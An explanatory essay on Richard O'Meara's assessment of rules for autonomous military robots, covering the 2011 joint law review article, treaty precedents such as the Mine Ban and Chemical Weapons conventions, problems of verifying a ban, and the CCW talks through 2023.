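# Richard O'Meara on arms control precedents and their limits for robotic weapons

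## O'Meara's assessment of the rules for military robots

Armies use robots to watch, carry loads, clear explosives and attack. Around 2010, most armed robots were controlled remotely by a person who chose the target and fired. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers have argued for years over whether existing law can govern such weapons or whether states need new arms control, meaning agreed limits on acquiring, developing, testing, deploying, transferring or using a weapon. Richard M. O'Meara, a retired US Army brigadier general, lawyer and teacher of global affairs, took up the question early, between about 2010 and 2014.

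O'Meara had been an infantryman and then a lawyer before he took up the subject of military robots. His published curriculum vitae lists service in Vietnam in 1969 and 1970, a law degree from Fordham in 1975 and about three decades as an army lawyer, much of it in the reserve while he ran a law firm. From 1996 to 2000, as a brigadier general, he advised the army's senior lawyer on a reserve force of 3,000 attorneys and paralegals. He also taught the law of war to military and civilian personnel in countries including Chad, Cambodia, Rwanda and Iraq. He became a fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2009 and received a doctorate from Rutgers in 2011.

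### The texts and the question of authorship

O'Meara's views on robots are spread over four texts. He wrote a chapter, "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technologies", for the MIT Press volume *Robot Ethics* (2011). *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011), a law review article by eleven authors including O'Meara, surveyed existing rules and the kinds that states might add. In April 2012 he spoke on a panel at We Robot, a robotics law conference at the University of Miami, and Iacovelli, who was in the audience, described the panel in *The Next Drones* (2012). O'Meara's short book *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (2014) covered robotics alongside nanotechnology, cyberwar, human enhancement and non-lethal weapons.

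In the opening chapter of *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century*, O'Meara writes that innovation is now "democratized", meaning that almost anyone can take part, and that it flourishes in unregulated spaces. He quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who argued that military technology drove civilian technology from 1914 to 1989, but that civilian computing and communications now drive military technology. If that is right, much of the technology in military robots is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and rules addressed only to armies will miss a good part of it.

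The joint article is the fullest of the four texts in open circulation, but it has eleven authors, which makes it hard to tell which parts O'Meara wrote. All eleven belonged to the robotics group of a consortium on emerging military technologies that the Stockdale Center had helped to found. They included the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the philosopher Patrick Lin, who also co-edited *Robot Ethics*. Part IV, on existing governance, reads much like O'Meara's writing. It gives a verdict on the "contemporary governance architecture" for military robots, a phrase that also opens the titles of his solo chapter and of a paper he gave in 2010 at the McCain Conference, a Stockdale Center meeting on the ethics of new military technologies. A lesser clue is that a footnote in Part IV cites the 1962 amendments to US drug law, an unusual reference for an article about robots but a subject on which O'Meara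 had published in 1980.

None of this proves who drafted each part. A note in Part II credits that part's material to Arkin's book, but no note assigns Part IV to O'Meara, and ten other people signed the article. Part IV is most safely described as a group position that O'Meara probably shaped. Part V, on binding treaties, and Part VI, on non-binding arrangements, are group work, and only his signature connects them to him. The article also can't be cited as O'Meara's case for or against a ban, because Marchant and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have not tried to prescribe a specific action or form of oversight.

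### A patchwork, and a test for it

Marchant and colleagues wrote about "lethal autonomous robots", or LARs, by which they meant robotic weapons that can use lethal force without human control or intervention. They placed LARs in the near future, which fits a little awkwardly with their own examples of existing weapons. Without human help, the US Navy's Phalanx gun could already search for, track and engage a target, and the CAPTOR sea mine could fire a torpedo. They dealt with these cases by noting that a human was still in charge of the deployment, though not as a direct supervisor. They conceded that the boundary was hard to draw. They described a LAR as a set of technologies that people combine for a purpose, and the same chassis may carry cargo one day and a gun the next.

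In 2011 no law or treaty dealt specifically with military robots. Instead, a patchwork of other rules applied. Separate treaties covered biological and chemical weapons, land mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and the United States had not joined all of them. A treaty binds a state that has not joined it only where its terms have become customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The patchwork also included the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which sets out how war may be fought with any weapon.

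The other safeguards were weaker. Engineers, physicians and psychologists had codes of ethics, but these dealt mainly with duties to clients and conduct toward competitors, and rarely with what a technology might do to society. South Korea had proposed a code of ethics for robots, but its terms were still unwritten and its chief concerns were social, such as people becoming addicted to robot company. Watchdog groups could tell the public what laboratories were building, and one of them, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had formed in 2009 to campaign for a treaty. The group saw no urgency in the US government about coordinating policy on emerging technologies, but its evidence was a 2008 report by a presidential advisory council on nanotechnology, which is thin support for a claim about robots.

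To judge the patchwork, Marchant and colleagues set out four features of governance that gets people to comply. The rules set clear expectations, so that everyone knows which problem they address. They lay down realistic norms, which people can meet under existing political, cultural and legal constraints, rather than ideals. All stakeholders have some part in making them. The results can be measured, so that someone can amend the rules when they fail. The group drew on writing about "good governance" in economic development, where a United Nations body had listed eight characteristics, including transparency and accountability, neither of which appears by name among the four.

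Against these standards, O'Meara found the existing architecture "wholly inadequate to the task". He added that there was considerable professional, national and international infrastructure to support a set of goals and prohibitions. The two statements are compatible, since the infrastructure could support such rules but nobody had used it to create them.

Marchant and colleagues do not apply the criteria one at a time, so the reader has to work out how the rules fare on each. The rules fail the first because none named robots, and so none gave designers or commanders instructions for dealing with them. They also fail the third fairly clearly, at least in the case of the professional codes, which each profession wrote for itself. The fourth is less clear because international law does require states to assess new weapons.

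The second mark is somewhat suspect. If good rules are those that existing politics will allow, then a ban that the major military powers oppose fails by definition, whatever its merits. By that standard, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines would have looked unpromising from the start, because the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of it. The group's stated aim has a similar bias. They wanted innovators to consider long-term effects and users to know the likely ramifications, ideally at the design stage, without "too heavy of a legislative hand". Such a system would inform people about a weapon but might never stop one, and the four marks offer little help in deciding when a weapon ought to be stopped.

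### Five principles and a weapons review

The law of armed conflict is the most developed part of the patchwork. Marchant and colleagues draw five principles from its treaties and write that the United States acknowledges and generally honours all of them.

The first principle prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Governments accept it but disagree about what it covers. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a medical test, under which a weapon would be unlawful if, for instance, it killed more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent in hospital. The United States and most of the international community rejected the test, and critics objected that it ignored military necessity. Even the agreed principle does little to restrict robots, because it concerns the injury a weapon causes. MAARS, a newer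 ground robot the article describes, could carry an ordinary M240B machine gun, whose bullets do the same damage whether a soldier or a program aims the gun. Part IV does not address this difficulty.

Military necessity, the second principle, permits force that the law does not otherwise forbid and that is indispensable for making the enemy submit quickly with the least loss. Applying it requires knowing what would count as victory. Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental loss of life and damage to property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Discrimination, which many lawyers call distinction, requires attacks to aim at specific military objectives and rules out methods whose effects cannot be limited to those objectives.

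Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns these last two, and the article presents both sides. Arkin's material in Part II suggests that robots might one day comply better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when identification is uncertain, and because they feel neither fear nor anger. Part III cites Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert who doubts that robots can tell combatants from civilians, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks judgements of proportionality depend too much on context for machines to make them reliably in the foreseeable future. The group left the matter open. Iacovelli's account of the Miami panel illustrates the practical difficulty. He wonders whether a programmer would have to set a minimum ratio of armed to unarmed people before the machine could fire, and how that ratio would work in Afghanistan, where many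 civilian men carry rifles.

Command responsibility, the fifth principle, makes superiors liable if they fail to act when illegal conduct is foreseeable. Elsewhere in the article, Marchant and colleagues warn that large programs interact in untested ways, that no individual can predict their behaviour with certainty, and that a robot which learns is even harder to predict. They do not connect the two points, but it seems to follow that the less anyone can foresee what a weapon will do, the more easily a commander can argue that its illegal conduct was unforeseeable.

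In addition to these principles, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons. Each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers compare the weapon with the treaties and customary rules that bind their state, and they need evidence about its design, its actual performance and its effects on health and the environment. This review is the closest thing in existing law to a mandatory check on autonomous weapons before they reach the battlefield. However, each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not provide for anything like the inspections, counts and data exchanges that parties to an arms control agreement use to verify one another's compliance.

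The article makes two mistakes about the Protocol. Its text dates the Protocol to 1997, although its footnotes correctly give 1977, and it describes the United States as "not a signatory", although the United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Either way, the Protocol does not bind the United States as a treaty. Marchant and colleagues thought it "could well set the standard" for appropriate conduct. O'Meara's panel in Miami went further a year later. As Iacovelli reports, the panelists held that the United States was already bound because the Protocol's rules had become customary law for all states.

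Either way, outsiders have trouble finding out whether a review has taken place. Iacovelli cites the American Civil Liberties Union's request for documents on the legal basis of US drone strikes. The Central Intelligence Agency refused to confirm or deny that such documents existed. The example is imperfect, because the legal basis for a strike is a separate question from the legal review of a weapon, but it shows how little a government may choose to disclose.

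Part IV's conclusion is milder than "wholly inadequate". Marchant and colleagues find that the principles would impose some limits on LARs but are unlikely to be enough on their own, because their meaning is ambiguous and their binding force uncertain. Ambiguity is the better reason, since few governments deny that discrimination and proportionality bind them, but it is hard to say what either principle requires of a machine.

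### What O'Meara told the Miami panel

The 2012 remarks are O'Meara's own, but they are reported second-hand. Iacovelli, a database specialist writing for an opinion website, attended and quoted him, but no transcript accompanies the quotations.

According to Iacovelli, O'Meara said that hundreds of thousands of people were alive because operators had been trained to comply with the law of war. The account gives no source for the figure, which seems hard to establish and is better read as the conviction of a man who had spent years giving such training. O'Meara added that the rules protect soldiers on both sides, which gives an army a reason to follow them even when it has no sympathy for the enemy.

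He was much less hopeful about commanders left to themselves. He quoted Cicero's line that in time of war the laws are silent. Speaking from what Iacovelli calls a selfish military point of view, O'Meara said that he "doesn't want to fight fair". A general wants every weapon that might shorten a conflict or reduce casualties, because commanders feel responsible for returning sons and daughters to their families unharmed. This is a persuasive account of commanders' incentives, and a reason to doubt any scheme that relies on armies to give up useful weapons voluntarily. The panel was no more hopeful about the procurement system, where officials "in a bureaucratic drill" were unlikely to ask their superiors for a discussion.

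O'Meara also said that people "steeped in ethics", not 25-year-olds, should make targeting decisions. He had asked "who does your ethics?" in many military and corporate settings, and the usual answer was nobody.

These remarks are in tension, though Iacovelli does not record anyone on the panel pursuing the point. The safeguard O'Meara trusted most was a trained person at the point of decision. An autonomous weapon removes that person, so whatever the training used to accomplish has to be done earlier, by the programmers, the reviewers and the officers who decide where to send the machine. Those are largely the people he had been asking about.

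## Treaty bans and the problem of verification

A legal review under Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons, whereas a treaty can forbid a weapon outright and give other states a way to check compliance. In Part V of the joint article, Marchant and colleagues consider what a treaty on LARs might contain. They thought the wisdom of seeking one was "far from clear", but set out the options in case governments decided to try. O'Meara may have contributed less to this part than to Part IV, since one co-author, Jared Silberman, was a US Navy lawyer specialising in arms control.

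They sorted existing agreements into six categories by the activity each one restricts. The table gives one of their precedents for each.

| Activity | Precedent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States without nuclear weapons may not make or otherwise acquire them |
| Research and development | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No party may develop chemical munitions |
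| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
| Deployment | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) | The United States and Russia each cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012 |
| Transfer | Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions (1999) | Parties may export heavy weapons but must report the exports every year |
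| Use | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | Using poison, poisonous gas or expanding bullets is a crime |

Drafters can combine these as their goals and political support allow. The second row is limited because few treaties, if any, forbid all research that might help someone build the weapon.

Marchant and colleagues remark that someone could draw up a similar list of ways to monitor, verify and enforce such rules, but they do not provide one. For robots, that list is probably more important than the list of rules, because breaches of some of the six kinds of rule are easier to see than others. Other countries can detect the fallout from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but a test of a drone that picks its own targets looks, from a distance, much like a test of one that waits for an operator.

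### Mines, poison gas and germs

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the article's example of a treaty that restricts nearly everything at once. The article lists bans on developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping and transferring anti-personnel mines, but it leaves out use, which is the first thing the treaty forbids. Governments had already tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the rules they agreed in 1996 fell well short of a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. The willing states negotiated it among themselves, and at the final talks in Oslo a two-thirds vote could settle a dispute. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, did not get it and stayed out. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122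 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997.

Verification under this treaty is light. Parties report every year on their stocks and minefields. They can ask one another for explanations and can collectively send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate. Campaigners do much of the monitoring through an annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*. This works fairly well because mines leave plenty of evidence in depots, the ground and hospitals.

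The treaty's definition of a mine bears directly on robots, though Marchant and colleagues do not discuss it. It covers devices designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty therefore allows a soldier to use a Claymore, a small American mine that sprays steel balls, if he watches the target and presses the trigger himself, but not if he rigs it to a tripwire and leaves. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to draw a similar line, which in the Claymore's case depends on whether a tripwire is attached.

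The Chemical Weapons Convention has far stronger machinery. Marchant and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe it as a flat prohibition on chemical munitions and the treaty on biological weapons as "more nuanced". The chemical treaty also defines toxic chemicals partly by purpose, and it lets parties hold them for industry, medicine or research if the types and amounts fit that purpose. This exception is necessary because so many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.

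Inspection makes the chemical rules workable. Parties declare their weapons, and their chemical plants above certain thresholds, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whose inspectors visit military sites and private factories. Any party may also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. By July 2023 the organisation had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that parties had declared, which does not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on to attack with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to treat water, and a state can legally hold tonnes of it.

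The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test but no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no medical, defensive or other peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to deliver them in war. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then built a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

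Marchant and colleagues make their one substantial point about verification when they discuss this treaty. They write that restrictions based on quantity or intended use can be "exceptionally difficult to verify, at least without highly intrusive inspections". They do not explain why, but one reason is that a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax to test it on, so finding the bacterium does not prove that the laboratory is making weapons. Quantity is a poor guide too, because a technician can grow a large batch from a small vial in days and destroy it before a visit. Inspectors therefore have to judge what the staff intend to do, which they can only infer from records, equipment, interviews and odd details, such as a vaccine plant having no customers.

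### Why a count of drones would say little

Marchant and colleagues never apply this point to robots. The most likely place to do so would be their short passage on civilian applications, which mentions an underwater vehicle that oceanographers used before the military sent an altered version to Iraq. But that passage is about what might happen when military robots enter civilian life, and it doesn't discuss inspection.

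They come closer a page later, where they argue that a LAR is in many ways "more of a cultural construct than a technology" and that what matters about it is intent, so rules focused on the technology may be misplaced. This is in tension with their remark on the biological weapons treaty. If rules about the technology miss the point, and nobody can easily verify rules about intent, there is little left that a treaty on LARs could usefully regulate. The article contains both halves of this dilemma but does not connect them, so the dilemma is an inference from the group's work and cannot be cited as their conclusion.

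Aegis, the computer system that controls weapons on US Navy ships, is a good illustration of the verification problem. It has four settings, all of which use the same hull, radar and missiles. On "semiautomatic", people control the decision to fire. On "automatic special", they set the priorities and the computer works out how to carry them out. On "automatic", people are still in the loop but the system works without their input. On "casualty", it does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship.

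O'Meara discusses "democratized" innovation in *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century*, but draws no conclusion about inspections in that passage. A reasonable inference is that inspectors who wanted to find every autonomous weapon would have to look well beyond arsenals, into software companies, universities and workshops that fit cameras to commercial drones. The chemical industry accepted similar inspections, but chemical plants are large, fairly few and hard to move.

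A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify by counting than traditional arms limits. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) capped each bloc at 20,000 tanks, and inspectors could visit a base and count them. Suppose, in a hypothetical case found in neither the article nor O'Meara's work, that inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons visit a base with 100 drones. The drones need human approval before they fire, so the inspectors record no autonomous weapons. The following week the army installs a software update that removes the need for approval. The base now has 100 autonomous weapons, though the drones look the same as they did during the inspection.

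Inspectors could ask to read the software. The army would object, with some reason, that this would teach a rival how to jam or deceive its drones. Even if the army agreed, the inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read was the code on the aircraft, and that nobody changed it after they left. The problem also hurts honest states, because an army that keeps its operators in charge has no simple way to prove it. A nervous neighbour may assume the worst and remove its own operators from control.

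Negotiators have faced related problems before. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to distinguish bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not by visible differences related to that role. Armed drones offer few visible signs of whether they are autonomous or remotely controlled. A missing antenna would show that a drone can't wait for an operator's approval, but a drone with an antenna could be either type. States could instead cap the total number of armed drones, which inspectors could count. But the cap would apply equally to the remotely controlled drones that most armies want to keep, and each state could still make its whole quota autonomous.

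### Groups outside the treaty and states that leave it

Marchant and colleagues, who feared that transnational terrorists might use LARs, caution that even a treaty with excellent inspections binds states and reaches armed groups only indirectly. The chemical and biological treaties, for instance, oblige each party to outlaw the forbidden activities on its own territory. If O'Meara is right about democratized innovation, this caution applies more strongly to robots than to most weapons, because a group that can buy a drone and adapt free software has less need of a sympathetic government.

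The second caution is that treaties usually depend on consent. A state may refuse to join, or join and later leave. When the group wrote this in 2011, the Mine Ban Treaty seemed more likely to gain members than lose them, and they noted that the United States was considering whether to join. It never did, and five European states have since withdrawn: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026, and Poland, which Global Rift lists as the last of the five, on 20 February 2026.

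The five states that withdrew all border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and all acted after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They left lawfully, and because the treaty requires six months' notice, other states knew in advance. If a state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving during the war, so it declared instead that it had "suspended" the treaty until the war ended. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule therefore failed in the situation it was written for, because Russia was a greater threat to Ukraine than any legal consequences.

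The harm to civilians is harder to attribute. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and partly blames new use, production and acquisition. But the figure includes casualties from explosive remnants of war as well as mines, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) traces the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Because Myanmar never joined the treaty and the European withdrawals took effect too late to explain deaths in 2025, the figures better illustrate the harm from states staying outside the treaty than from states leaving it.

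The treaty still has about 160 member states, including Norway, which also borders Russia. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from a British mine-clearance charity, reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025. The withdrawals are nonetheless a bad sign for a ban on robotic weapons. Anti-personnel mines are cheap, old and of limited military value, yet five democracies withdrew from the ban when a hostile neighbour kept its own mines. O'Meara's commander, who does not want to fight fair, would presumably value a good autonomous weapon more than a mine. A state that wanted such a weapon might not give six months' notice of withdrawal if it could secretly change the software.

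In a footnote, Marchant and colleagues mention two ways around the need for consent: customary law and the UN Security Council. The Council can bind every UN member. Its Resolution 1540 (2004), for example, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution might help keep autonomous weapons from terrorists, but it could hardly restrain the leading military powers, because the United States, Russia and China can each veto it.

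### The campaign for a ban

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) knew that governments might refuse. Its founders were Sharkey, Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Their early demands included narrow bans on military robots in space and on nuclear-armed robotic systems. At a workshop ICRAC organised in Berlin a year later, most of the experts backed a much broader ban on developing, acquiring, deploying or using autonomous robot weapons.

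Larger organisations soon took up the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict, and that states should begin assessing the technology before anyone had armed it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, followed in 2013. In SafeGround's *Stay In Command Transcripts* (2024), Mary Wareham, one of the campaign's leading figures, explains that the coalition was careful to ask for a pre-emptive ban on future weapons, not existing ones. This was politically shrewd, since no navy would have to give up its Phalanx guns. It also makes verification harder, because an update can turn an existing weapon into the kind the ban is meant to prevent.

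Asaro's answer to the spread of such weapons, in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), is "Ban them." His confidence reflects a view that E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* attributes to campaigners, that changing social norms shape what governments do. The essay also quotes Sharkey's description of autonomous weapons as "evitable". A little unfairly, it cites the joint article alongside writers who call prohibition "unrealistic, ineffective, or dangerous". The group doubted that a binding treaty was practicable in the short term, but they did not rule one out later.

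The landmine campaign is the obvious model, and Marchant and colleagues cite it as proof that a non-governmental group can lead the way to a ban. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and governments signed the treaty only five years later. The campaign against autonomous weapons has lasted more than three times as long. One difference is that mines had maimed people in dozens of countries by 1992, so campaigners could introduce diplomats to victims. People who want to ban a weapon before it has been used have no victims to introduce, although a ban on blinding lasers succeeded without many.

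Campaigners also value stigma, the shame that a ban attaches to a weapon even among states that have not signed. Stigma seems to restrain governments fairly well until they feel threatened. MAG credits the Mine Ban Treaty with inspiring the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the United States, though never a party to the mine treaty, pledged in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. The Trump administration cancelled that pledge in 2020 and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

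The argument that a robot treaty, like the mine treaty, could manage without inspectors is weakest in assuming that violations would be visible. A journalist who finds a mine in a field can show that someone laid it. But a building hit by an autonomous drone looks the same as one hit by a drone with an operator, so the public may never learn which kind was used.

ICRAC members Mark Gubrud and Altmann tried to answer the verification problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They proposed that every remotely controlled weapon keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the command to fire. The state would keep the record secret but give the treaty organisation a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the record that changes if anyone alters it. If another state disputed an attack, the accused state would open only that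 record to inspectors, who would check that it still matched the hash.

The scheme is clever because it inspects the attack, which involves a human decision that can be documented, rather than the weapon, whose hardware reveals little. It would also spare armies from handing over their source code. Its weakness is that a matching hash shows only that nobody changed the record after it was lodged, not that the record was true when the state made it, so the recording equipment would also need protection against tampering. Even a genuine record would prove only that a person approved that particular attack, and the same drone might be able to carry out another without approval.

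Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, addresses that gap more directly, with mechanisms for inspecting military AI systems and then checking them continuously. Continuous checks could in principle catch the update in the 100-drone example. But an army would have to keep monitoring equipment in its own weapons during wartime. Its rivals would have to trust that equipment, and the army would have to believe that it did not also reveal the weapons' locations.

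## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Inspections and hashes are useful only if there is a treaty to enforce. Governments have pursued one mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980. It is a framework convention, a treaty that begins with a process and few duties and adds binding protocols later. The main text deals with membership and procedure, and five protocols contain the limits on weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

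A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols and can decline the rest, so members may have quite different duties. Members adopt new protocols by consensus, so one state's objection defeats a proposal. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore block it for everyone, even though it could let the others adopt it and not accept it itself. It may want to block it because a widely accepted protocol stigmatizes a weapon and may in time help to form customary law.

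Marchant and colleagues noted that new arms control agreements are usually freestanding, but they thought the CCW was worth exploring as a vehicle for some or all restrictions on LARs. They made this suggestion as a group, in Part V, and nothing ties it to O'Meara in particular. They mention that more than 100 states had ratified the convention, but not that the United States, Russia and China are all parties, though none of the three joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

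### A rule about wounds

The legal route they proposed is less convincing. They wrote that the case for restricting LARs under the CCW would be most effective if it rested on the principle in the convention's preamble that bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

That principle concerns what a weapon does to a body, as the protocol on undetectable fragments shows. Glass or plastic splinters put a soldier out of action no better than steel ones, but surgeons can't find them, so the extra suffering has no military purpose. Autonomy concerns who or what chooses the target, and the machine gun on MAARS, for example, inflicts the same wounds either way. The group partly admitted this in a footnote, noting that some robotics experts think LARs are particularly unlikely to cause such suffering.

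The rule has always been a comparison of physical harm with military need. Artillery terrifies people, but that does not make it unlawful. For the same reason, the argument is not rescued by saying that being killed by a machine is degrading and that this is a kind of suffering, though many people do feel that way.

The rule is also hard to measure. The Red Cross's rejected medical test, SIrUS (for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering"), set thresholds for death rates of 25 per cent in the field and 5 per cent in hospital. A weapon would also have failed if it caused a specific disease, abnormal bodily state, permanent disability or disfigurement, grade 3 wounds (the most serious in the Red Cross classification), or effects with no well-recognised and proven treatment.

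In the part of the article that O'Meara probably shaped, Marchant and colleagues say that the operative word is "specific" and that the criteria therefore cover technology designed to do more than disable an enemy. That reading fits the criterion on disease and disability, but the criteria on death rates, wounds and treatment do not contain the word.

The mortality thresholds depend on medical care as well as on the weapon, a problem the article doesn't raise. Suppose the same model of rifle hits 100 soldiers in each of two battles. In one, helicopters arrive within the hour and 20 soldiers die in the field. In the other, evacuation takes a day and 30 die. The rifle passes in the first battle and fails in the second, although the bullets did the same damage. The thresholds could also give perverse results for robots. A machine that shot only enemy fighters, accurately and in the chest, might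 well exceed 25 per cent, while one that sprayed a market with bullets and hit most people in the legs might not.

### Indiscriminate attacks

The CCW's full title also refers to weapons with indiscriminate effects, which looks like a better basis for the argument because the objection that robots cannot tell fighters from civilians is about discrimination. The group set out the rule of discrimination in Part IV but did not base their CCW argument on it.

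Under the rule against indiscriminate weapons, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could aim it at a military target or contain its effects, and few autonomous weapons fit that description. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles over open sea endangers almost no civilians, but the same gun set to fire at anything that moves in a city would be indiscriminate. The rule is therefore a better basis for restricting where, when and against what armies use autonomous weapons than for banning them entirely. It would also restrict them less as they improved. If Arkin's hopes came true and robots learned to tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, the rule would give no reason to forbid them, so people who think a machine should never decide to kill need a new rule that requires human control.

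The CCW's protocol on mines, amended in 1996, is a precedent for such restrictions. A mine waits, senses and fires without further instructions, and Marchant and colleagues list anti-personnel mines among devices that are robotic "by some definitions". The amended protocol requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. A comparable rule could require an autonomous weapon to switch itself off after a set time or outside a set area. Marchant and colleagues did not draw this comparison, though it seems more relevant to the problem than their argument about injury. However, the weakness of the amended protocol's rules led to the Mine Ban Treaty.

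### What Protocol IV did about lasers

People who want a ban inside the CCW usually point to Protocol IV on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995, before any army depended on such weapons. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, meaning the victim must stand closer than 20 feet to see what most people see from 200. This medical threshold works where SIrUS failed because it measures one injury that one kind of weapon is built to cause.

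The protocol provides for no inspectors, and Marchant and colleagues point out that it prohibits use and trade but not development or stockpiling. Armies may still dazzle people temporarily. They may also use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage an enemy's sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone, as long as they take feasible precautions. The ban covers only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so it does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars.

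These gaps help explain its success. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross then spent several years gathering medical and military evidence. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind permanently. It gave up fairly little, since it kept the rangefinders and guidance lasers its forces relied on. Blinding lasers also threatened the armies that might buy them, because an enemy with a cheap laser could blind a pilot.

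Autonomous weapons resemble blinding lasers in that campaigners wanted states to act early on both, and the permitted and forbidden versions of each can share most of their parts. A laser rangefinder may be able to blind, so the drafters of the laser ban relied on what the designers intended. But if an army set out to blind soldiers, doctors could recognise the similar retinal burns on hundreds of people, whereas no wound shows that software chose the target. Autonomy is also useful in nearly every kind of weapon, especially when jamming cuts the link to an operator, while blinding was a minor use of lasers.

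Protocol IV may still be a useful model for drafters, because a ban on use and trade alone would not require anyone to search laboratories for forbidden software. China took a similar position in 2018, when it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its definition of these weapons was so narrow that it would have excluded most weapons anyone was likely to build.

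### The talks from 2014 to 2026

In Part VI of the joint article, Marchant and colleagues argue more generally that formal agreements take too much time and money to negotiate, adapt poorly to changing circumstances, and may not be practicable for LARs in the short term. The talks on autonomous weapons are the obvious test of this argument.

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons began as informal meetings at the CCW in 2014. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes what followed. In December 2016 a review conference, which the parties hold about every five years, set up a group of governmental experts. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, but in 2019 the parties endorsed a list of guiding principles instead. The next review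 conference, in December 2021, extended the discussions but did not authorise negotiations. By May 2023 there was still no consensus even on what a lethal autonomous weapon was, and the group adopted four sets of non-binding conclusions. That July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that work without human oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

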